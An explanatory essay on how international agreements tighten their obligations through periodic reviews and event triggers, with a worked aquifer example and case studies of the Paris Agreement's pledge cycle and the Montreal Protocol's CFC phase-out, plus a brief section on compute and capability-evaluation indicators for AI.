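# Periodic Review and Event-Triggered Escalation in International Agreements

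## How can an agreement provide for its own tightening?

An international agreement can include rules for changing its own obligations after states have signed it, commonly through periodic reviews or event triggers. In a periodic review, the parties reassess their obligations on dates fixed in advance, regardless of what has happened in between. An event trigger is a condition, also agreed in advance, that changes the obligations or prompts a decision on them when it is met, such as a certain tonnage of fish landed or an outbreak of disease that threatens to cross borders. Governments have used both methods, separately and together, for the climate, the ozone layer, fisheries and epidemics.

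Both methods respond to the fact that states usually have to sign while they are still unsure how large a danger is and what it will cost to reduce. Some governments will stay out of an agreement if its limit is strict enough for the worst case, because that limit will look wasteful if the danger turns out to be small. But a limit that everyone accepts today may be far too loose in ten years. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argued that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect changing circumstances to alter what they gain from an agreement, and that a limited duration insures them against this. Koremenos therefore predicted that states would use limited durations more when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less when doing so is costly. This prediction held in a random sample of agreements. In *Flexibility provisions in the design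 of international law* (2016), Koremenos also calls uncertainty a major source of reneging, and infers that states are less likely to break an agreement that allows for it.

Most of the agreements sampled in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* run for a limited time, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. An end date forces the parties to renegotiate, but if the talks fail, the obligations lapse even when the danger they address is growing. The alternative is to make the agreement permanent and leave only the level of the obligation open. The UN climate convention of 1992 did this. As Wiener and Felgenhauer recount in *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime* (2024), it set the objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate without defining what level was dangerous, gave industrialised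 countries an aim for the year 2000, and left later targets to future protocols.

### An invented example: one aquifer, four countries

Suppose four countries pump water from one coastal aquifer. If they pump too much, seawater seeps in and ruins the wells for decades, but nobody knows the safe limit. They agree to share a cap of 100 million cubic metres a year and want a way to lower it.

Countries that have agreed to a cap could meet every five years, review the new evidence, and set the cap for the next five. This is periodic review, and it allows the cap to move in either direction. If the countries add a rule that no new cap may be higher than the last, they have a ratchet, which is a rule or expectation that revisions may not loosen obligations.

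Regular reviews do not always make rules stricter, as American air-pollution law shows. Congress requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its health standards for six pollutants every five years. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that these reviews had tightened some standards and relaxed others. The agency also fell behind the five-year timetable, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits had led to court orders. The record was worse elsewhere in the federal government, where McCray and colleagues found six promises to review rules every two, three or five years and could not confirm that any agency had kept one. These were national rules, backed by courts, whereas the parties to a treaty can seldom count on a judge to make them start a review.

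The four countries could drill monitoring wells along the coast and agree that the cap will fall to 70 million cubic metres if chloride in the well water exceeds 250 milligrams per litre, rather than on a fixed date. The chloride reading is the indicator, meaning the quantity or event on which the trigger depends. The threshold, the value at which the trigger fires, is 250 milligrams per litre.

The wording determines the default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree on anything. One draft might provide that above 250 milligrams the cap falls to 70 million unless all four countries decide otherwise. Another, with the same wells and threshold, might only require the four countries to meet and consider a lower cap. A country that profits from pumping gains nothing by obstructing the talks under the first draft, but under the second it can keep the old cap by refusing to agree.

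The methods also differ in lag, the time it takes to detect a change in the world, decide on a new obligation and bring it into effect. Suppose technicians sample the wells every six months and need two months to check the results, and farmers get six months' notice of any new cap. Detection then takes up to eight months. An automatic trigger needs no time for a decision, so its lag is at most 14 months. Under five-yearly review, the same reading might arrive just after a meeting and wait five years for the next one. If the meeting agrees on the spot, the lag is at most 74 months, a little over six years, and averages around three and a half years (if the salt is equally likely to cross the threshold at any time). A trigger that only opens negotiations brings ministers together sooner than a review does, but its total lag has no upper limit because the negotiations might never end.

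### What opens the matter, and what happens if nobody agrees

The usual contrast between dates and triggers runs two questions together. It suggests that a date brings talk and a trigger brings action, as if the thing that opens the matter also settled the default. Wiener and Felgenhauer come closer to separating them. They place rules on a range from static, where a single decision stands for ever, to fully adaptive, and they divide planned updating into a discretionary kind, such as an expert committee's judgment that a regulator adopts, and an automated kind, where a policy adjusts when an indicator reaches a set value. (Their example of automation is a carbon market that releases extra allowances from a reserve when the price climbs too high. That loosens the limit, so it is a relaxation condition: a condition, agreed in advance, under which obligations become looser.)

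However, tightening can also happen automatically on a set date, without an indicator, and an event may only start a discussion. There are therefore four combinations of trigger and result, and all of them appear in real agreements.

| | If nobody agrees, nothing changes | If nobody agrees, the obligation changes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A date opens the matter | National climate pledges under the Paris Agreement | The Montreal Protocol's schedule for ending CFCs |
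| An event opens the matter | A World Health Organization (WHO) declaration of a health emergency | The trigger level for Antarctic krill fishing |

UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 climate treaty, has deadlines and something like a ratchet, but no default that tightens commitments. Each country must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the one before. Because each country writes its own pledge, tightening depends less on agreement among the parties than on whether each government acts. If a country submits a weak pledge, or none, the treaty does not set a numerical target in its place, and the compliance committee must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

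The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, reverses the burden by making cuts automatic and requiring a decision for exceptions. UNEP's *Article 2A*, the current treaty text on CFCs (the refrigerant and aerosol gases that thin the ozone layer), cuts each country's consumption to 25 percent of its 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. The zero limit applied unless the parties decided to allow uses that they considered essential. A fixed schedule alone involves no reassessment, so it can reflect only what the drafters knew when they wrote it. An earlier version of the article, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, addressed this by adding a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The automatic cuts would go ahead even if the review did not speed them up.

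For epidemics, an event starts the process, but an official decides whether to escalate. The International Health Regulations, as amended by the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The Director-General then determines whether it is one, after consulting the state concerned and taking advice from an emergency committee. No number of cases or deaths automatically triggers a declaration. A declaration leads only to temporary recommendations, which do not bind states and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

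The catch limit for krill, the small crustaceans on which much of the Antarctic food web depends, shows how a default can keep a strict limit in force while governments disagree. *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024), from CCAMLR, the commission of governments that regulates fishing in Antarctic waters, sets a limit of 5.61 million tonnes a season for four areas of the Southern Ocean. But until the members agree how to divide that total among smaller zones, it holds the catch to 620,000 tonnes, about 11 percent of the full limit. The fleet reached the lower limit on 12 August 2026 and had to stop more than three months early, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). The governments ended their October meeting without revising the rules, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). An older CCAMLR measure used the same 620,000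 tonnes to much weaker effect, and the two measures differ in the same way as the two aquifer drafts. Under the older measure, passing that figure brought in limits for the smaller zones, but those limits were still "to be agreed", and no rule specified what would apply if the members failed to agree.

The four types describe single provisions better than whole treaties. The Paris Agreement, for instance, took effect through an automatic event trigger, thirty days after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had formally joined. It also lets any country strengthen its pledge between the five-yearly dates.

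### False alarms and misses

A trigger is only as reliable as the link between its indicator and the danger. Suppose a storm surge washes salt into the monitoring wells for one season. The reading passes 250 milligrams, the cap drops to 70 million cubic metres, and farmers lose part of a harvest. The aquifer was never at risk, so this is a false alarm. The trigger can also miss a real danger. If seawater enters along a stretch of coast with no wells, the readings stay at 180 milligrams while the aquifer turns brackish.

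With a given set of wells, the countries can mostly only reduce one error by increasing the other. A threshold of 200 milligrams would give earlier warning of real seepage but more false alarms from storms, while a threshold of 400 would ignore most storms but let real seepage go further. Requiring two high readings in a row would screen out a single bad season but add another six months to the lag. Drilling more wells would reduce both errors, but it would cost more. Reviews have a similar problem. *Loosening the ties that bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, and greater uncertainty about that division makes limited duration and renegotiation more attractive. Noise, meaning variation in results that the agreement did not cause, makes renegotiation less attractive because it hides how well the agreement is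 doing.

A worse kind of miss occurs when the parties choose the wrong thing to measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on airborne particles began with visible black smoke, which the agency measured as the total of particles suspended in the air. Studies later found that smaller particles were most strongly associated with ill health, and the agency moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres across, then to those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues describe a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews, and wonder whether the agency would have redefined the problem as readily without a duty to keep reopening it. That is hard to settle from one case. But an automatic trigger based on total particles would have kept using that measure until someone rewrote it, which is a fairly strong reason to include some form of review even in an agreement that relies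 mainly on a trigger.

### The terms as they apply to AI

No binding treaty on AI has yet used either method, so the available experience comes from company policies, EU law, bodies that assess the technology, and draft treaties. Much of it concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Two indicators come up repeatedly, training compute and capability evaluations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training starts, so detection time is short, but it only loosely indicates what the model can do. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. It measures the danger much more directly but usually comes later. The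 score also depends on how skilfully the testers draw the ability out, so a model may score below a threshold and still have the ability the threshold was meant to catch.

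## Has the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle raised ambition?

Most parties to the Paris Agreement have filed their latest pledges, usually late, and those pledges barely changed the warming analysts expect by 2100. The effect of earlier rounds is harder to judge because solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same decade.

### What the treaty requires at each step

Under Article 4 of the treaty, a country must prepare a pledge, formally called a "nationally determined contribution", file it in a public registry and pursue policies aimed at meeting it. The country does not have to meet the pledge, since the UNFCCC text defines it only as a contribution that the country "intends to achieve".

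Every five years, each country must make a pledge that goes beyond its last one and reflects its "highest possible ambition", and each government judges for itself what that phrase means. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a pledge meets these requirements, because some pledges limit total emissions, some limit emissions per unit of economic output, and others promise a cut from the country's own forecast. Article 4.11 lets a country strengthen its pledge between rounds, but the agreement has no equivalent provision for weakening one.

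Experts then review each country's reports on its emissions and on progress towards its own pledge. They can point out areas for improvement but are not asked to judge whether the pledge was large enough. That question comes up only in the global stocktake, which Article 14 scheduled for 2023 and every five years after that. The stocktake assesses "collective progress", so no step in the cycle produces a finding that a particular country has pledged too little. The stocktake's outcome "shall inform" the next pledges "in a nationally determined manner", so each government decides what, if anything, to do in response. The ozone treaty, by contrast, specifies the size of the cuts.

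Governments accepted these terms partly because they require so little. A legal note from the United Nations attributes the agreement's almost universal acceptance to its mix of common procedures and content that each country chooses for itself. Leaving is also easy, since a country can withdraw on one year's notice after three years in the agreement.

The cycle is slow even when every government meets its deadlines. The first stocktake ended in late 2023. It was meant to inform pledges due in February 2025, which set targets for 2035. If the next round follows the same pattern, a problem that governments identify in the 2028 stocktake will affect pledges due in 2030, with targets for 2040.

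### Late pledges and a wide gap

The climate news site Carbon Brief's article *UNEP* reported that 95 percent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. By that September, 64 parties had submitted or announced one. Sixty of them produced 63 percent of global emissions, so the count of countries somewhat overstates the delay. The total had reached 163 by 9 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for that month's climate conference. That left about thirty parties with no new pledge 21 months after the deadline.

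There is some evidence that the first stocktake influenced the new pledges. The same draft refers to "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes in them. But only a third of the plans submitted by the end of September 2025 expressed support for its best-known outcome, a call for "transitioning away" from fossil fuels. Governments made even less use of their right to strengthen pledges between rounds. Carbon Brief reported that just 13 countries, with under 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets.

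The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the cuts that the temperature goal requires. UNEP's October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that full delivery of the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. That is about a quarter to a third of the 45 percent cut needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as low as possible. The pledges also fall 6 billion tonnes a year short of a path that stays below 2°C, even if countries deliver the parts that depend on outside help.

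UNEP also had to change the scenario it measures the gap against. Until 2025 it used one in which deep cuts began in 2020 and warming passed 1.5°C by little or nothing. That scenario is no longer possible, so the 2026 edition assumes that deep cuts start in 2025, and that warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes under the new scenario and would have been 25 billion under the old one. Governments promised nothing more to bring about this reduction of over a third, but a reader who followed only the headline gap from year to year could mistake it for progress.

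Temperature projections avoid that problem, though they have others. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives UNEP's latest figures, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives its figures for the previous two years. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives estimates from a separate group of analysts.

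| Projected warming by 2100 | If countries meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 edition | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 edition | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 edition, from Deccan Chronicle | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

Small changes in UNEP's warming projections from one edition to the next mean little. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in its own methods, and expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". Climate Action Tracker reached a similar conclusion after the round closed. Its projection from 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C, while its projection from current policies was slightly higher than in 2021. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports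 UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at current levels, the length of one round, adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

### Did the cycle bring 4°C down to 2.6°C?

The case for the cycle usually rests on a longer-term comparison. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (3 December 2026), Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, argued that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN climate cooperation, against about 2.6°C if countries carry out all current pledges. His claim covers UN cooperation as a whole, which includes finance, reporting and the annual conferences as well as the five-yearly pledges, though people often cite the two numbers as proof that the Paris Agreement works.

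The comparison favours the agreement because the 2.6°C figure assumes that governments do everything they have promised. Under current policies, UNEP expects 2.8°C. The 4°C starting figure is also uncertain. The draft conference decision made the same claim more carefully, attributing that figure to "some projections" from before 2015. UNEP notes that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, so some of the apparent fall may come from forecasts that were too pessimistic.

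The low price of clean power could also explain the improvement, even if the pledges had no effect. By Stiell's own figures, renewables made up over 85 percent of the generating capacity added worldwide last year, and more than 90 percent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. UNEP says solar and wind have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. A government that expects cheap solar panels will build them whether or not it has a pledge to file, and it can then include the resulting emissions cut in its next pledge.

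One weakness of this rival explanation is that government policy helped make renewables cheap. Governments subsidised early solar and wind farms, partly for the sake of the climate, and manufacturers cut their costs as they produced more. An agreement that made governments and investors expect steady demand for clean power could have sped up the fall in costs. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But policies and prices affect each other, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement.

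If the five-year cycle were the main cause of progress, projections should improve with each round of pledges. They did improve over the decade as a whole, but Climate Action Tracker describes collective action as having "essentially stalled" for the past five years. That period includes the first stocktake and the whole round of pledges that followed, which was the first time the process worked as designed. It therefore seems likely that the agreement helped somewhat in its early years and that the stocktake has added little so far. Technology probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

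### What an experiment found about peer review

Because we can't observe the past decade without the Paris Agreement, some economists have tested its design in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Germany play a game in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep each chip or contribute it to the group. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the probability of that loss fell linearly, reaching zero if the group contributed all 100 chips.

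In the game, black chips represent cheap emissions cuts and red chips expensive ones. A group has only 25 black chips, so it cannot contribute more than 50 chips without giving up red ones. Beyond that point, each extra red chip costs its owner €1 and earns them €0.45. Of that, €0.05 is a payment and €0.40 comes from a 2-percentage-point reduction in the chance of losing €20. The same chip earns the five players €2.25 in total. Each player ends with €24 if all cooperate fully, but €14.50 if each follows self-interest.

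Before contributing, each player proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Players then announced individual pledges. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Players contributed in two stages and could see what the others had given after each stage. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. This review came after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another, and at the end in the third. The grades did not affect how much money players earned.

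The review affected what players said more than what they contributed. In every version, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. A review after the pledges or at the end raised players' proposed targets by about 13 chips. Contributions rose most, by 19 percent, when players knew a review would come at the end, which cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That increase in contributions was of borderline statistical significance (P = 0.112), and the increases in the other two versions could easily have arisen by chance.

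Groups also differed widely. Of the 39 groups, 11 gave at least 75 chips and 6 gave 50 or fewer, which made their loss certain. Almost none of the successful groups had a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, whereas the failed groups averaged more than 1.5 such players. When some players held back, others who had been willing to cooperate cut their own contributions in the second stage. Nearly everyone who pledged little gave little, and so did some who pledged a lot.

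Peer review might work better in real climate politics than in this game, because governments face voters, campaigners and each other year after year, whereas the students had only one round that counted. But the game was also simpler than real negotiations, since it had only five players, who had perfect information about contributions and could compare pledges in identical chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures, such as agreements on particular gases or sectors.

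The ratchet has done worse than review in experiments. In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2021) ran a repeated game in which players could not contribute less than in the previous round, and in some versions had to contribute more. Players started with smaller contributions, because a generous start would commit them to generosity later even if others took advantage of it. Contributions then rose, but not enough to make up for the low start. Under the Paris Agreement, each government decides what counts as progress, which probably weakens both the fear of being locked in and the pressure to contribute more.

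More frequent rounds may do more to raise ambition. *More Frequent Commitments Promote Cooperation, Ratcheting Does Not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) combines experiments with simulations and finds that people build trust more safely when they can revise their commitments often. Each step is then small, and a player who meets a free rider loses less before reacting.

### Why self-chosen pledges attract many countries and small cuts

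Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, asks what such a procedure should produce even if every government bargains rationally. In this model each party proposes only its own contribution, and then all parties must accept the whole set or face a delay. A low offer saves money but may lead another party to reject the set. If nobody is sure how much delay the others will tolerate, each party has a reason to add something to its offer. Harstad shows that party *i* then chooses the pledge that maximises

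$$U_i \times \prod_{j \neq i} U_j^{\,w_{ij}}$$

where $U$ is a party's gain from having an agreement and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that party *i* in effect gives to party *j*'s gain. A weight of 1 everywhere would correspond to traditional bargaining over everyone's cuts together, as in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty with binding targets for industrialised countries. A weight of 0 means pure self-interest. The weights depend on the uncertainty about delay and vary from pledge to pledge, so some other set of pledges would leave all the parties better off.

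Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions that a country cuts brings every country a benefit of 1, and the marginal cost to the country making the cut equals the number of units it has already cut. A selfish country cuts 1 unit, while the best outcome for the group is 10 units each. If each country gives every other country's gain one fifth the weight of its own, it cuts 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 units, which is nearly three times the selfish level but still far below the best level for the group.

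But all ten countries will stay in. A country that left would save 3.42 in costs but lose 3.6 in benefits, because the remaining nine would cut less. Under Kyoto-style bargaining with full weights, a member of a four-country club would save 7.5 by leaving and lose only 6, so the largest stable club has three members. In this example, the shallow agreement produces 28 units of cuts in total, compared with 16 under the Kyoto-style agreement.

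That ranking depends on the assumptions. Eichner and Schopf compared the two approaches in a model with many periods in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (2021). They also found a large coalition under Paris-style bargaining and a small one under Kyoto-style bargaining, but for a large set of economies the Kyoto version left everyone better off. In the published version of Harstad's model, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023), the predictions about participation, emission quotas and investment in technology are broadly consistent with how the two treaties differ.

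The model may be too optimistic about Paris because any party in it can hold up the deal if it finds someone else's pledge too small. In the actual cycle, a government files its pledge in the registry and no other government has to accept it. The others can only complain, do less themselves next time, or leave.

### The science may arrive too late for the 2028 stocktake

Ministers launched the second global stocktake on 18 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. It will end at COP33 in 2028. Roychowdhury (2026) reported in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* that the governments at the launch agreed that the world is off track and that the stocktake must use the best available science, but did not agree on when that science should be ready.

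The main source is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its seventh assessment consists of three working-group reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis that governments have scheduled for 2029. Governments have not agreed on a timetable for the three reports. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, traces the deadlock to January 2024, and the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

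Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, so that the findings can inform the stocktake and, through it, the next pledges. One expert told Keating that missing the stocktake would be a "major historical break" that opponents would use to weaken the Paris Agreement.

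Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted the faster schedule, for reasons reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). India said that a rush would shut out scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming in general, a wider job than serving one treaty's reviews. Saudi Arabia pointed to overlapping reviews and the limited staff of many governments, and objected to a work plan driven by the political priorities of a "select group". Russia thought there was little risk that a longer schedule would lose authors or leave the literature out of date. Some of these countries sell a lot of oil, gas or coal and could gain from a weaker stocktake, but that does not make the complaint about capacity false. Kenya, which has much less fossil fuel to protect, makes it too.

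The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables. The two fastest would deliver the last of the three reports in September or October 2028, and the slowest would deliver it in July 2029. But the technical phase of the stocktake, when experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even the fastest timetables would have only the first report ready by then, and the other two would reach ministers shortly before COP33. The IPCC chair acknowledged in a paper that publishing all three before June no longer looked feasible.

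Part of the problem is that an IPCC assessment takes about seven years while the stocktake happens every five, so the two can line up only occasionally. The panel noticed the mismatch in 2017 and considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping the seven-year cycle and writing special reports for the stocktake. The group that studied the options could not agree on one. More frequent pledges, which did well in laboratory experiments, would make the mismatch worse unless governments relied on shorter scientific updates.

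On 4 December 2026, governments approved the IPCC's budget for 2027, averting a funding crisis at the end of the month, but deferred talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) to a March meeting in Singapore. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, who called the panel's upbeat announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

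COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the proposed "Antalya pact" collapsed because the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it for lacking clear language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

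The draft of 16 November included a request that countries "revisit and strengthen" their pledges before the second stocktake. The conference adopted no pact, so it did not make that request, though governments may still strengthen their pledges. Governments also failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain. Under the UN climate talks' draft rules of procedure, the guidance automatically goes onto the agenda of the next session.

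## Why did scheduled assessments work better for the ozone layer?

The Montreal Protocol also schedules its reviews, but its first two led countries to replace a promise to halve CFC consumption by the late 1990s with a ban from 1996. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The review procedure probably contributed to this. However, it has done little about some other gases that damage ozone, and comparing them with CFCs helps to show what else the reviews needed to succeed.

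### How a panel's finding reaches the negotiators

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures "Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information (UNEP, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts, which must report within a year. Article 6 does not require the parties to tighten the measures after an assessment.

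There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the ozone layer and the gases that destroy it. Its four co-chairs come from a British university, a Rwandan university and two US agencies, and hundreds of scientists write and review its reports, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (NOAA, 2026). The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out where industry could stop using a chemical, how soon and at what cost. Its experts include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. They know which substitutes work, but some of their employers have products to sell, which could bias their advice.

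The panels' reports go first to a working group open to all parties, which usually meets mid-year, and then to the annual meeting of the parties, which decides. The 2026 talks on the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' phase-outs, followed this route. In May the technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28–1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Delegates questioned the panel in Bangkok in July. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) reports that the United States objected to "maximalist" scenarios, while China and other developing countries asked for funding to match the panel's estimate. A smaller contact group then drew up a list of further calculations for the panel to make. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) sets out this list for the November meeting.

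The parties finally agreed on $695 million, just over half of the panel's lowest estimate, and $335 million of that was unspent money from earlier years. The panel gave the negotiators a common starting point, but it could not make them accept its number. (The large unspent balance also gives some support to the donors' complaint that earlier estimates were too high.)

### From a 50 percent cut to a ban in five years

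When governments adopted the treaty in September 1987, scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole but had not firmly established that CFCs caused it. The first schedule covered five CFCs and limited each industrialised country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports). The final cut would reduce consumption to 50 percent of the 1986 level unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise in light of the Article 6 assessments.

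The evidence against CFCs became much stronger within months, and the first panels reported in 1989. The scientists found that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country made the 1987 cuts. The technology panel concluded that countries could eliminate at least 95 percent of the five CFCs by 2000. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate all of them by then.

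The next reports, at the end of 1991, found ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. The technology panel now thought that industrialised countries could end virtually all consumption between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties chose 1996.

| Agreed in | Cuts in CFC consumption from the 1986 level, industrialised countries |
|---|---|
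| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

Under the Montreal schedule, a country that consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have consumed a total of 435,000 tonnes between the start of 1994 and the end of 1999. The London schedule would have allowed 245,000 tonnes and the Copenhagen schedule 50,000, apart from any exemptions for essential uses. Together, the two revisions removed almost 90 percent of what the original treaty allowed over those six years. Developing countries had a grace period, and their ban on CFCs began in 2010.

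Once the treaty covers a substance, the parties can tighten its schedule by an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. An adjustment needs a two-thirds majority and, since the 1990 London Amendment, majorities among both industrialised and developing countries. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Article 6 set a minimum frequency, and in these early years the parties moved faster than it required. The Copenhagen meeting came only 29 months after the London one. In February 1992, NASA reported record levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over the far north, and within days President George H. W. Bush moved the American phase-out forward to the end of 1995. The 1991 assessment had prepared the case for an earlier date, but alarm over the Arctic probably made it easier for politicians to accept.

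### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole.

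The 2026 assessment updates this work. Its authors have released the executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of December.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. NOAA (2026) reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres, because an unusually strong polar vortex had trapped cold air over Antarctica. The agency still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. One NASA veteran estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

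Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that two newer threats, space debris and emissions from "feedstocks", could delay recovery beyond those dates by up to a decade. Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The treaty exempts them from its limits on the assumption that very little escapes, and the parties postponed a decision on them in 2025.

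### What made the ozone schedule effective?

The success of one treaty can't show which of its features mattered. But the parties have used the same panels and calendar for several gases, so any differences in results between the gases must come from something other than the panels or calendar.

Nitrous oxide is the most useful comparison. It destroys ozone, and at the July 2026 meeting Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance that the treaty does not control. Lesotho proposed that the panels do more work on it, then withdrew the proposal. Most human emissions of nitrous oxide come from fertiliser and manure on millions of farms, and farmers can't simply switch to another product as a refrigerator factory can. Almost four decades of scheduled assessments have not produced a limit on it, which is fairly strong evidence that expert panels and fixed dates are not enough.

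Nitrous oxide differs from CFCs in both its number of producers and its lack of substitutes. Halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires, helps to show which difference matters more. Only a few companies made it, and industrialised countries stopped new production in 1994, but airlines still depend on recycled stocks because aircraft makers have been slow to adopt replacements. The parties were still discussing this dependence in July 2026. They also allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the 1996 ban, and they exempted farm uses of the pesticide methyl bromide that they considered critical. In each case a lack of good substitutes led to exceptions or delays, which suggests that substitutes mattered more than the number of producers.

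The substitutes were ready partly because of regulation, though. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had wound down its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The 1987 schedule gave replacements a future market, and in March 1988 the company said it would stop making CFCs. The small number of producers did help here, because the companies that would lose CFC sales were well placed to sell the replacements, whereas few coal companies are well placed to sell solar panels.

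The technology panel's advice seems to have strongly influenced the dates, since both revisions came close to what the panel had called feasible. That may be partly because panel members anticipated what governments would accept. Even so, a government that wanted more time had to argue with engineers who had reviewed the uses one by one. The Paris stocktake has no equivalent panel. The IPCC assesses ways to cut emissions across whole economies, but it does not advise the parties on how soon a particular industry could stop using a particular fuel.

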